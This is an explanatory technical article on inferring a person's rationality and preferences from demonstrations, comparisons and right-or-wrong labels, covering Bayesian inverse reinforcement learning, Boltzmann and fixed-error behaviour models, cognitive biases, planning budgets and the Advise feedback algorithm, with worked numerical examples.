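# Inferring how rational a person or agent is from feedback and behaviour

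## What the observer sees and what can be inferred

Inferring rationality from behaviour means estimating how well someone's choices serve their goals, based on what they do or the judgements they give. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study this problem. Economists face it when they predict how people would respond to a new tax. In machine learning, it arises when a program learns from people who make mistakes, for example by imitating their driving or by having them mark its answers right or wrong. The observer, which is the person or algorithm drawing the inferences, sees actions and judgements but not the goals behind them, and the same action can be sensible under one goal and foolish under another.

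### A walk home

The problem is usually formalised as a Markov decision process. This model has states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what they can do in each state), probabilities for which state comes next, and a reward function, which gives each state and action a number representing how much the person wants it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) treats the model as the common ground between economists' and computer scientists' work.

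A woman can walk home from a railway station by the main road or through the park. The main road takes 8 minutes, 6 of them beside heavy traffic. The park takes 12, and a fork halfway through leads to a loop around the pond that adds 5 minutes. In this example, she loses one point for each minute of walking and another for each minute beside traffic. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions she takes in them, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The return is −14 by the main road, −12 straight through the park and −17 by way of the pond. (Many treatments also discount later rewards, but this makes little difference on a short walk.) Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, she might walk through the park on nine evenings in ten and never take the loop around the pond.

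The Q-value of an action is the total future reward she can expect if she takes it now and acts well afterwards. Turning into the park has a Q-value of −12, even on an evening when she then goes around the pond and ends up with −17, which is worse than she would have got on the main road. The first turn was still right, and her mistake came later, at the fork. An observer who judged the first turn by that evening's total reward would wrongly conclude that it was a mistake.

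If she does not mind traffic, the main road has a penalty of 8 and the park 12, so turning into the park becomes the mistake. So the observer cannot judge her choices without some idea of what she wants.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns an observation into a revised degree of belief:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the data. P(data | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. The left-hand side is the posterior. P(data) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

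Suppose the observer gives even odds to "she dislikes traffic" and "she does not mind it", and expects a person who dislikes traffic to take the park on 80% of evenings and anyone else to take it on 20%. One walk through the park raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 80%, and a second raises it to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. The observer assumed the expected rates of 80% and 20% rather than learning them from watching her. They are a behaviour model, which is an assumed rule linking a person's reward function to the probability of what they do. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same two walks would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to only about 60%.

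In realistic tasks the hypotheses are whole reward functions. To compute the likelihood of one, the observer usually has to work out the Q-values it implies, which means solving the planning problem that the person faced. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an algorithm may have to do this thousands of times. Their algorithm instead proposes Q-values first and derives the rewards from them, which takes much less computation.

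### An action, a person and a planner

"Was that rational?" is an ambiguous question. It may be about a single action, which is rational if no other action available in that state had a higher Q-value. The answer is then yes or no, even if the observer can only assign a probability to it.

The observer may instead want to infer how rational the person is. In the Boltzmann model, one of several models of behaviour, this is a number, β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses the common convention that β runs from 0, for someone who picks at random, to infinity, for someone who always picks the best option. A single action is weak evidence about β, because someone who picks at random among four options will pick the best one a quarter of the time, and careful people sometimes make mistakes.

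A single score for rationality leaves out the pattern of a person's mistakes. A planner includes it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Two commuters might have the same tastes and both take the best route on nine working evenings in ten. One makes mistakes at random, while the other makes them only after a fortnightly late shift, when she always chooses her route by looking no further than the first minute of the walk. Anyone who only counts mistakes will give them the same score and will predict the second commuter badly after her late shifts. Planners are also much harder to infer than scores, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine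 both the planner and the reward function.

### Kinds of evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many forms of behaviour and feedback as choices from a set of options, called the choice set. The person makes each choice more or less well, as measured by their own reward function.

| Evidence | Choice set | Bears most directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have taken | the reward function; the rationality level, if the observer knows the reward function; the planner, if the demonstrations cover many situations |
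| Right-or-wrong label | the two labels | whether the labelled action was optimal; the annotator's consistency |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | which trajectory has the higher reward; the annotator's noise |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot's arm | every push the person could have given | the reward function in the neighbourhood of the robot's current trajectory |
| Stop command | stopping the robot or letting it go on | whether the rest of the trajectory was worth having |

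Labels are the most direct evidence about a single action, but researchers disagree about what they mean. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence of whether the action was optimal, and object to the older practice of converting them to rewards of +1 and −1. They model the annotator, who gives the labels, with a feedback consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. Jeon and colleagues instead cite experiments in which people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so they treat "wrong" as a preference for the trajectory the annotator had in mind. A decent but suboptimal action should be labelled "wrong" on the first reading, but may be labelled "right" on the second if the annotator expected worse.

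Labels and comparisons also involve a second party, because an annotator judges the behaviour of another actor, often a machine. Errors in the labels are therefore evidence of the annotator's reliability, not the actor's competence. When a commuter demonstrates a route, by contrast, the actor is also the source of the evidence.

What an observer can infer from a choice depends on the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a grid with a rug in it, where the unknown reward function has one weight for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. If a person compares two paths and prefers the one around the rug to the one across it, and that choice is exactly optimal, it rules out the half of the possible weightings on which going on the rug is good. It doesn't constrain the weight on the goal, because both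 paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, they are choosing it over every other path, including those that never reach the goal. An exactly optimal demonstration therefore also rules out the weightings on which reaching the goal is bad.

Comparisons are sometimes a better choice than demonstrations, which can be much harder to give. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person acted very suboptimally, even when the rationality level was the same for both.

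The observer often has to guess the choice set, and a wrong guess distorts everything inferred from it. When a person stops a robot, for example, Jeon and colleagues assume the alternatives are to freeze the robot where it is or to let it carry on. Ghosal and colleagues assume the person has seen the whole planned trajectory and picks the best moment to end it. If the trajectory has ten steps and the person chooses at random, the observed stop has a probability of one half under the first assumption and one in eleven under the second.

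### Two research traditions

Inverse reinforcement learning works mainly from demonstrations. It starts from behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed an early version of the problem for engineers, which was to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for it. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy. A reward function that is zero everywhere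 always fits, for example, because it makes every policy optimal. This ambiguity can be harmless when the goal is imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The ambiguity is a problem for an observer who wants to grade the expert's choices. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the most important advance for such an observer by replacing the single best-fitting reward function with a probability distribution over all reward functions.

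Economists independently developed closely related mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice. Researchers in both traditions try to recover the reward function rather than just a record of habits, because the reward function still applies when circumstances change. If the council closes the park, the commuter's past routes are little help in predicting her next one, but her dislike of traffic is still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale use of the method, in which researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

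Preference learning starts from people's judgements between options. Its statistical basis is Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies to the forced choices of language models. Under this law, each option's value varies at random around an average, so people usually, but not always, choose the better option. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler rule in 1952. Each option has a strength, and the probability that it is chosen is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an option of strength 3 has a 75% chance of being chosen over one of strength 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) treats this rule as a model of a noisy annotator. Companies now use it to train language models, partly because people often find it much easier to compare two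 answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In their example from a public dataset, a person who had asked for the president of South Africa preferred the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma". If the person had chosen Zuma, the observer would have had to decide whether the choice was a slip or reflected an out-of-date belief. Such comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 100 points to every answer's reward would not change which ones people are predicted to prefer.

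### Ten choices at a junction

The role of the behaviour model is easiest to see when the observer knows the goal. Suppose a person comes to a junction with four exits, and the observer knows which exit is best. Over ten evenings, the person takes the best exit nine times and one of the others once. The observer considers three hypotheses with equal priors. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of the ten choices under it.

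| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the ten choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1⁹ × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 10% errors, spread evenly over the other three exits | 0.9⁹ × (0.1/3) ≈ 0.0129 | over 99.99% |
| Random | 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 | under 0.01% |

If the slip came on the last evening, strict optimality was the most probable hypothesis until then, with a posterior of about 72% after nine correct choices. The tenth choice reduces that to zero. Even a prior of 99.9999% would have given the same result, because any prior multiplied by a likelihood of zero is zero, and no later run of correct choices can raise the posterior again.

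A hypothesis that allows for one slip in a thousand is not ruled out. Its likelihood is about 0.00033, some 39 times smaller than that of the 10% hypothesis, but after 36 more correct choices in a row its likelihood would be the higher of the two. An observer who believes that someone is close to perfect should therefore assume a small error rate rather than zero.

Rawat and Rust call the underlying problem statistical degeneracy. A strictly optimal policy normally prescribes a single action in each state, but real people in what looks like the same state do different things. Economists resolve this by supposing that the person sees something the observer does not. Perhaps the best exit was flooded that evening, in which case the person chose correctly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, on Rawat and Rust's account, treats this variation as error. For a one-off choice like this one,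 the two readings can produce identical probabilities, so the observer cannot tell from the ten choices which is right.

The calculation also made two assumptions. First, by multiplying, the observer assumed that each evening's choice was independent of the others once the hypothesis was fixed, and that the person did not improve along the way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimality likewise holds the person's policy fixed over time. Second, the observer assumed that errors were spread evenly across the three inferior exits. If all errors went to the second-best exit, the likelihood would be 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, if the person took that exit, and zero otherwise. So the observer needs a noise model, the part of the behaviour model that describes how errors are distributed, and it has to cover which wrong options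 the person chooses as well as how often.

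## Choosing a model of how people act

The standard behaviour models differ widely in how they spread a person's errors over the wrong options. Suppose someone chooses among three options worth 10, 9 and 0 to them.

| Model | Chance of the option worth 10 | Worth 9 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% error rate, split evenly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000033 |
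| Boltzmann, β = 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.00000000025 |

The fixed error rate and the Boltzmann model with β = 2.2 both predict that this person picks the best option 90% of the time, but they divide the other 10% differently. The Boltzmann model assigns nearly all of it to the option worth 9, and predicts that the person picks the worthless option about once in four billion choices. The fixed error rate predicts that the person picks the worthless option once in twenty choices.

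The difference matters when the person picks the third option. Suppose the observer initially saw a 99% chance that this option is worthless to the person and a 1% chance that they value it at 11, more than either of the others. With a 10% error rate, the choice raises that 1% to about 15%, so it was probably a mistake. With Boltzmann choice at β = 1, the 1% rises to 99.5%, because such a large mistake is very unlikely under that model.

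### Strict optimality and a fixed error rate

Under strict optimality, a person only takes actions that have the highest Q-value:

P(a | s) > 0 only if no other action in state s has a higher Q-value than a

One model assumes that the person always chooses an optimal action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists optimal choice, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy as the three models behind most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. The optimal-choice model has no noise parameter to estimate, and it suits an expert on a familiar task or a program that solves the planning problem exactly. If two actions are equally good, the person may split their choices between them in any proportion, so the model doesn't always predict a single policy. But it rules out any suboptimal action, so a single mistake is enough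 to refute it.

A fixed error rate ε repairs that with one extra number. With n options and a single best one:

P(best option) = 1 − ε, and P(each other option) = ε / (n − 1)

In a common variant called ε-greedy, the person picks at random from all the options, including the best, with probability ε. Both versions assume that the size of a mistake has no effect on how often people make it. This is plausible for pressing the wrong button in a lift, but much less so for choosing a flat. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, argues that rationality requires at least that better actions be more probable than worse ones. ε-greedy fails this condition because it makes all the inferior actions equally probable. The objection does not apply to right-or-wrong labels, where there is only one wrong answer. The feedback consistency C gives a fixed error rate of ε = 1 − C.

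### Boltzmann choice over actions and over trajectories

The Boltzmann model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s

For a given β, the model's predictions depend only on the differences in value between options. At β = 1, an option worth one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an option worth ten points more is 22,000 times as likely. The right β also depends on the units. If the observer measures the commuter's losses in seconds instead of minutes, every Q-value is multiplied by 60, and β has to be divided by 60 to give the same predictions. Pitis concludes that claims about the right β are meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

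The formula is inconsistent when a person makes a sequence of choices. Its Q-values are calculated as if the person will act well from the next step on, but the formula implies that they will keep making mistakes. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent alternative, in which the value of an action is the reward the person can expect given their future errors.

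Another version applies the rule to whole trajectories, as though the person chose the entire route at once:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return of the trajectory)

Maximum causal entropy starts from a goal instead. The person maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ × (reward at step t + (1/β) × entropy of the policy at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks later rewards. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a person spreads their choices. It is zero for someone who always does the same thing in a given state and highest for someone who picks at random. The solution is again a Boltzmann rule, but one that uses soft Q-values:

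soft Q(s, a) = the expected value of [reward + γ × soft V(next state)]

soft V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × soft Q(s, a))

The commuter's walk home shows how much these versions differ. Her return was −14 for the main road, −12 for going straight through the park and −17 for going by way of the pond. We set β to 0.2, which makes her fairly careless, and leave out discounting.

| Model | Value of turning into the park | Chance that she does |
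|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with ordinary Q-values | −12 | 60% |
| Boltzmann with self-consistent values | −13.3 | 53% |
| Boltzmann over whole trajectories | (none needed) | 67% |
| Maximum causal entropy | −10.4 | 67% |

With ordinary Q-values, the pond makes no difference. In the self-consistent version, it counts against the park because she will take the wrong turn at the fork on 27% of her visits. In the other two, it counts in the park's favour because two of the three routes home now go that way. A soft value is never lower than the value of the best action, and adding any action raises it, even a bad one.

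Skalse and Abate defend maximum causal entropy as a rough model of people with limited abilities, who avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. Their example is a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections that could go wrong. The defence is only partly convincing. Maximum causal entropy favours states with many good continuations, where a mistake does little harm, but unlike the self-consistent version, it subtracts nothing for the danger of a bad continuation.

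The trajectory model and maximum causal entropy agree here because the walk involves no randomness. Suppose instead that one route loses 5 or 15 points with equal probability, depending on whether a level crossing is open, while another always loses 9. The risky route is worse on average. At β = 1, maximum causal entropy gives it a 27% chance, as does Boltzmann choice over actions. The plain trajectory formula gives it 98%, because it weights the lucky trajectory as if the person could choose to find the crossing open. The trajectory formula is therefore safest where actions have predictable results.

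### Where the Boltzmann form comes from

The oldest argument for the Boltzmann form starts from the choice rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, which fails when some options are near-copies of others. It follows that people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength, as in Bradley and Terry's rule for pairs. Pitis derives exponentials by also assuming that the odds depend only on the difference in value. With options worth 10, 9 and 0, the odds of the first over the third must equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third. Since 10 = 1 + 9, the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials, exp(β × difference). With only two options,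 the odds can't be chained this way, so Luce's argument doesn't single out the Boltzmann form for pairwise comparisons. Any increasing function would do, so long as the two probabilities add up to one.

A different derivation starts from errors of perception. The person misjudges each option's value by a random amount and takes whichever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−x)), the choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Halving the errors doubles β. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the proof and notes that normally distributed errors don't yield this formula. They lead to the model that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) calls Thurstone–Mosteller. Yellott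 proved a converse in 1977, which Pitis cites. With three or more options and independent errors from a single distribution, Luce's assumption holds only if the errors are Gumbel.

It is hard to see why human misperception should follow a Gumbel distribution. If Gumbel and normal errors have the same standard deviation, a person comparing options worth 10 and 9 chooses wrongly 27% of the time with Gumbel errors and 29% with normal errors. For options worth 10 and 0, the error rates are one in 22,000 and about one in 57 million. Data from close choices would therefore barely distinguish the two distributions, but an observer who sees a gross mistake would draw very different conclusions depending on which one they assume.

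The same mathematics fits the economists' reading, in which the random part is real value that the observer can't see. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) shows that hidden, Gumbel-distributed rewards lead to the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy. This explains why the pond made the park more attractive. Having the choice is worth something to the commuter if her tastes vary from evening to evening, because she will sometimes want to see the pond. If the variation comes from her mistakes, the fork is only another chance to go wrong. The two readings therefore differ when a person has to decide whether to walk towards a future choice or away from it.

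The maximum entropy argument for the Boltzmann rule is based on what the observer doesn't know. A person who uses the rule with β = 1 to choose among options worth 10, 9 and 0 gets 9.73 on average. So does someone who takes the best option 97.3% of the time and the one worth 0 otherwise. If the observer knows only the average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of those that fit, so it assumes the least beyond that average. Jeon and colleagues connect this to satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, because the rule describes a person whose choices fall short of the best by a set amount on average. This is a good reason to use the rule when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people avoid large mistakes.

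Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offer an account of the person instead. Their agent starts with a default distribution p₀ over the options, perhaps a habit, and pays for every change it makes to it. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how improbable the result was beforehand, that less probable results cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this, so the cost of reaching an outcome with probability p is −(1/β) log p. The agent then chooses the distribution p that maximises

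Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

where U(x) is the value of option x. The solution is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(β U(x)), which is the Boltzmann rule if p₀ is uniform. Here 1/β is the price of deliberation. When thinking is free, β is infinite and the agent always finds the best option. When it is prohibitively expensive, β is zero and the agent follows its default. (A negative β would describe an agent that seeks out the worst option.)

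For the same three options, with β = 1 and a uniform default, an agent that always chooses the best option gets 10, minus 1.10 for deliberation, which leaves 8.90. An agent that doesn't deliberate gets 6.33, with nothing subtracted. The Boltzmann agent gets 9.73, minus 0.52 for deliberation, which leaves 9.21, the most any distribution can achieve.

A habit of choosing an option, represented by the default p₀, has exactly the same effect on behaviour as an additional liking for it, because p₀(x) exp(β U(x)) equals exp(β [U(x) + (1/β) log p₀(x)]). An observer who assumes a uniform default will therefore mistake the habit for a preference.

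Pitis regards the agreement between several of these arguments as evidence that the Boltzmann form is important, but this agreement is weaker evidence that the form describes people. Pitis's own axioms concern how an agent should choose, and the maximum-entropy argument would hold whatever people were like. The perceptual and deliberative accounts do make claims about people that an experiment could refute. For instance, if β reflects how hard it is to think through a choice, it should rise when people have more time.

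### Errors that point the same way

In the Boltzmann model with ordinary Q-values, the best action is always the most probable one, however careless the person is. Many human errors don't fit this model. For example, someone who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist makes the same mistake every week. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

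Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent such errors as changes to the Bellman update, the calculation that works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r is the reward for the step. A rational person repeats the update until the values converge, then takes the action that achieves the maximum. Each bias alters one part of the formula.

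| Bias | Change to the update | At the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | a lower γ, or only h rounds of updating | with γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts |
| Optimism | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′) × exp(ω [r + γ V(s′)]) | with very large ω, the person is certain of the best outcome; negative ω gives pessimism |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) becomes proportional to P(s′)ⁿ | with very large n, the person treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
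| Extremal bias | r + γ V(s′) becomes the larger of r and (1 − α) r + α V(s′) | with α = 1, only the best moment counts; with α = 0, only the immediate reward |

Myopia is the simplest model. Say someone can take 4 points now or 10 points in five steps. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 5.9 points now, so they should wait. A myopic person who plans with a γ of 0.7 values it at 1.7 and takes the 4 points.

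Optimism and the illusion of control can distort probabilities in opposite directions. Suppose a person can choose between a certain 3 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 2, so a rational person declines it. An optimist with ω = 0.1 acts as though the chance of winning were 40%, values the gamble at 4 and accepts. Under the illusion of control with n = 2, the apparent chance of winning drops to 6%, because this bias exaggerates whatever was already likely. A person with this bias has even more reason to decline than a rational person does, so this choice alone can't distinguish the two.

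Extremal bias reflects the finding that people judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. With α = 1, a holiday with one day worth 10 and four worth nothing ranks above one with five days worth 4 each, though the second is worth twice as much in total.

Chan and colleagues use the self-consistent version of Boltzmann choice, which they treat as another change to the update. It replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the choice probabilities. They model loss aversion by compressing all rewards logarithmically and then multiplying the losses by a constant. In their simulations, mistaking a systematically biased person for a noisy one could leave the observer worse off than making no inference at all.

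For some biases, the observer also has to decide whether the person knows about them. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile before buying, at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has paid and is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

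A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership intending to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't use the membership and never buys it. Skalse and Abate define separate Q-values for each type and build a Boltzmann model on each. All three people have the same reward function and the same discounting, but an observer who assumed the wrong type could easily conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about being fit.

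### Skill, learning and the cost of thinking

A single β implies that a person is equally careful everywhere. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function of the state, β(s), so that someone can be expert in one situation and clumsy in another:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s)), summed over the states on the trajectory

The model depends only on the product of β(s) and the cost, so we can't separate the two using one person's behaviour. Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a goal but differ in skill. There is little evidence for the model. It recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small grid world, but Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on 88 people playing a cooking game.

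The formula can also make a person more likely to choose a route just because they are less rational on it. If two routes each have a total reward of −4, and β is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the model predicts that the person takes the second route 88% of the time, because the lower β halves its penalty. Applying β(s) to the Q-values of the actions in each state avoids this, because a low β then makes choices in that state more random without making the state itself more attractive.

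How well people choose can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the Boltzmann rule does not model learning, because a person with a fixed β keeps making the same errors. It applies the rule to the person's current estimate of the rewards, and assumes that the average error in these estimates shrinks towards zero as the person makes more choices. Mistakes then come mostly from ignorance of the rewards at first, and mostly from noise later.

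Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. No value of β can therefore explain why a person might walk to their favourite exit from a maze when the route is obvious, but settle for one they like less when the route to their favourite is convoluted, even if it is the same length.

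Their alternative is a planning budget b, such as the number of steps a person looks ahead. The observer can't see the budget, and so averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, reward function, b)

This would be slow if the observer had to plan from scratch for every value of b. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that can stop at any time with a usable answer. A search twenty steps deep completes every shallower search first, so the observer gets the predictions for those depths with almost no extra computation.

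The first of three tests used mazes with five exits and simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's estimates of β did not differ significantly between the agents. However, the agents were built to follow the budget model's assumptions, so the test shows only that the method works when those assumptions are true.

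Results with people were much closer. In 46,994 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would understand a word. When the researchers fitted separate budgets for players of different skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. It did slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty, at 82.7% against 83.5%. With chess players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival model that varied how heavily players relied on intuition rather than search.

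The inferred budgets were more interesting than the predictions, because they varied as one would expect if a budget measures how much a person thinks. The weakest players of the colour game appeared to use words only literally, while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

People also save effort by choosing among ready-made plans. Cundy and Filan apply the Boltzmann rule to options that may each last many steps, such as taking a taxi or walking across town. The observer sees only the individual steps, so it has to add up the probabilities of every sequence of plans that could have produced them. For example, someone might take a taxi when borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been quicker. They may never have thought of the bicycle, but a model without ready-made plans might infer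 that they like taxis.

Computational rationality, a research programme that generalises these ideas, treats people as making the best decisions they can within the limits of their minds. Zhu, Katt and Kaski's *More Than Irrational* (AAAI 2026) applies it to memory. At each step, the simulated person forgets each stored sighting of an object with probability θ. The person forms beliefs from the remaining memories, then makes a Boltzmann choice using Q-values that account for the forgetting.

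Zhu and colleagues tried this in a T-shaped maze, where the person has to look at an object in a side room and then walk to the matching arm. With perfect memory, the person glances at the object and goes straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4 they look at it for longer, and at θ = 0.7 they turn back to check again. With no memory, they skip the side room and guess. A Boltzmann model that assumed perfect memory would have to treat turning back as noise, even though it is sensible for a forgetful person.

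The researchers then inferred θ from the actions by keeping many guesses about the person's memory and reweighting them after each step. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. For a person with θ = 0.4, 0.6 at first came out about as plausible as 0.4, because both lead to similar behaviour. All the people were simulated, and the observer already knew the maze and the form of the forgetting. It is still unknown whether the method would work on real people, who forget in messier ways.

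### What should guide the choice

The choice of model depends first on the observer's purpose. A wrong account of someone's preferences can be harmless if the observer only wants to imitate the person, but not if the observer wants to know what the person values or how rational they are. Then a model that separates preferences from mistakes may be better, even if it predicts slightly worse. This is the main argument for planning budgets in the colour game.

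An observer who knows what the options are worth can use the person's errors to choose between models. Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise favour a Boltzmann model, while a constant frequency favours a fixed error rate. Real data will often show both patterns, with many errors between close options and an occasional inexplicable one, and a mixture of the two models handles this well. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 99% of the time and picks at random otherwise, the worthless option in the opening example has a probability of 0.0034, a hundred times what the pure Boltzmann model gives it. A single slip then no longer overturns everything else the observer believes about the person's goals.

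If someone keeps making the same mistake in the same situation, the observer should look for a bias or a limit on planning rather than add noise to the model. Problems with equal stakes but different difficulty help to distinguish a bias from a planning limit. A short planning horizon should do the most harm when the good outcome is many steps away, whereas an optimist will make mistakes even in a one-step gamble.

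More flexible models have their own drawback, because their additional parameters can explain the same behaviour in several ways, as Lerner's β(s) and cost do. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes inference as projecting behaviour onto a family of planners chosen by the observer. The observer always gets back the planner that fits best, whether or not the person resembles any in the family. For example, a β of 2 estimated from a forgetful person can fit their observed choices, but it won't predict what they do once they have a notebook. Predicting choices under changed conditions, such as with more time or a reminder, is therefore a harder and more useful test of a behaviour model than its fit to the data used to estimate it.

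## Judging whether an action is optimal from right-or-wrong labels

For right-or-wrong labels, the noise model can be a single number C, the feedback consistency. Griffith and colleagues built an algorithm called Advise on this model. In their setting, a program learns to play a video game while a person watches and sometimes labels its latest action "right" or "wrong". Researchers usually call this person the teacher. The program is the observer, because it must infer from the labels which of its actions were optimal.

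Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors occur afterwards, for example when the teacher presses the wrong button. It applies each label to the action just performed, so a late label counts towards the wrong action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying idea, that human feedback is not a reward, as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

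### From labels to a probability

Suppose an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels in the same state. If the action is optimal, each "right" label is correct and has probability C, while each "wrong" label has probability 1 − C. If the action is not optimal, the two probabilities swap:

P(labels | optimal) ∝ C^u × (1 − C)^v

P(labels | not optimal) ∝ C^v × (1 − C)^u

With even prior odds, the posterior is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Dividing everything by C^v × (1 − C)^v leaves only the difference Δ = u − v:

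P(optimal | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Each net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C). That factor is 4 for a teacher with C = 0.8 but only 1.22 for one with C = 0.55.

| Net "right" labels | C = 0.2 | C = 0.55 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 15 | under 0.001 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |

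To become more than 95% sure that an action is optimal, the observer needs 3 net labels from the better teacher and 15 from the worse one.

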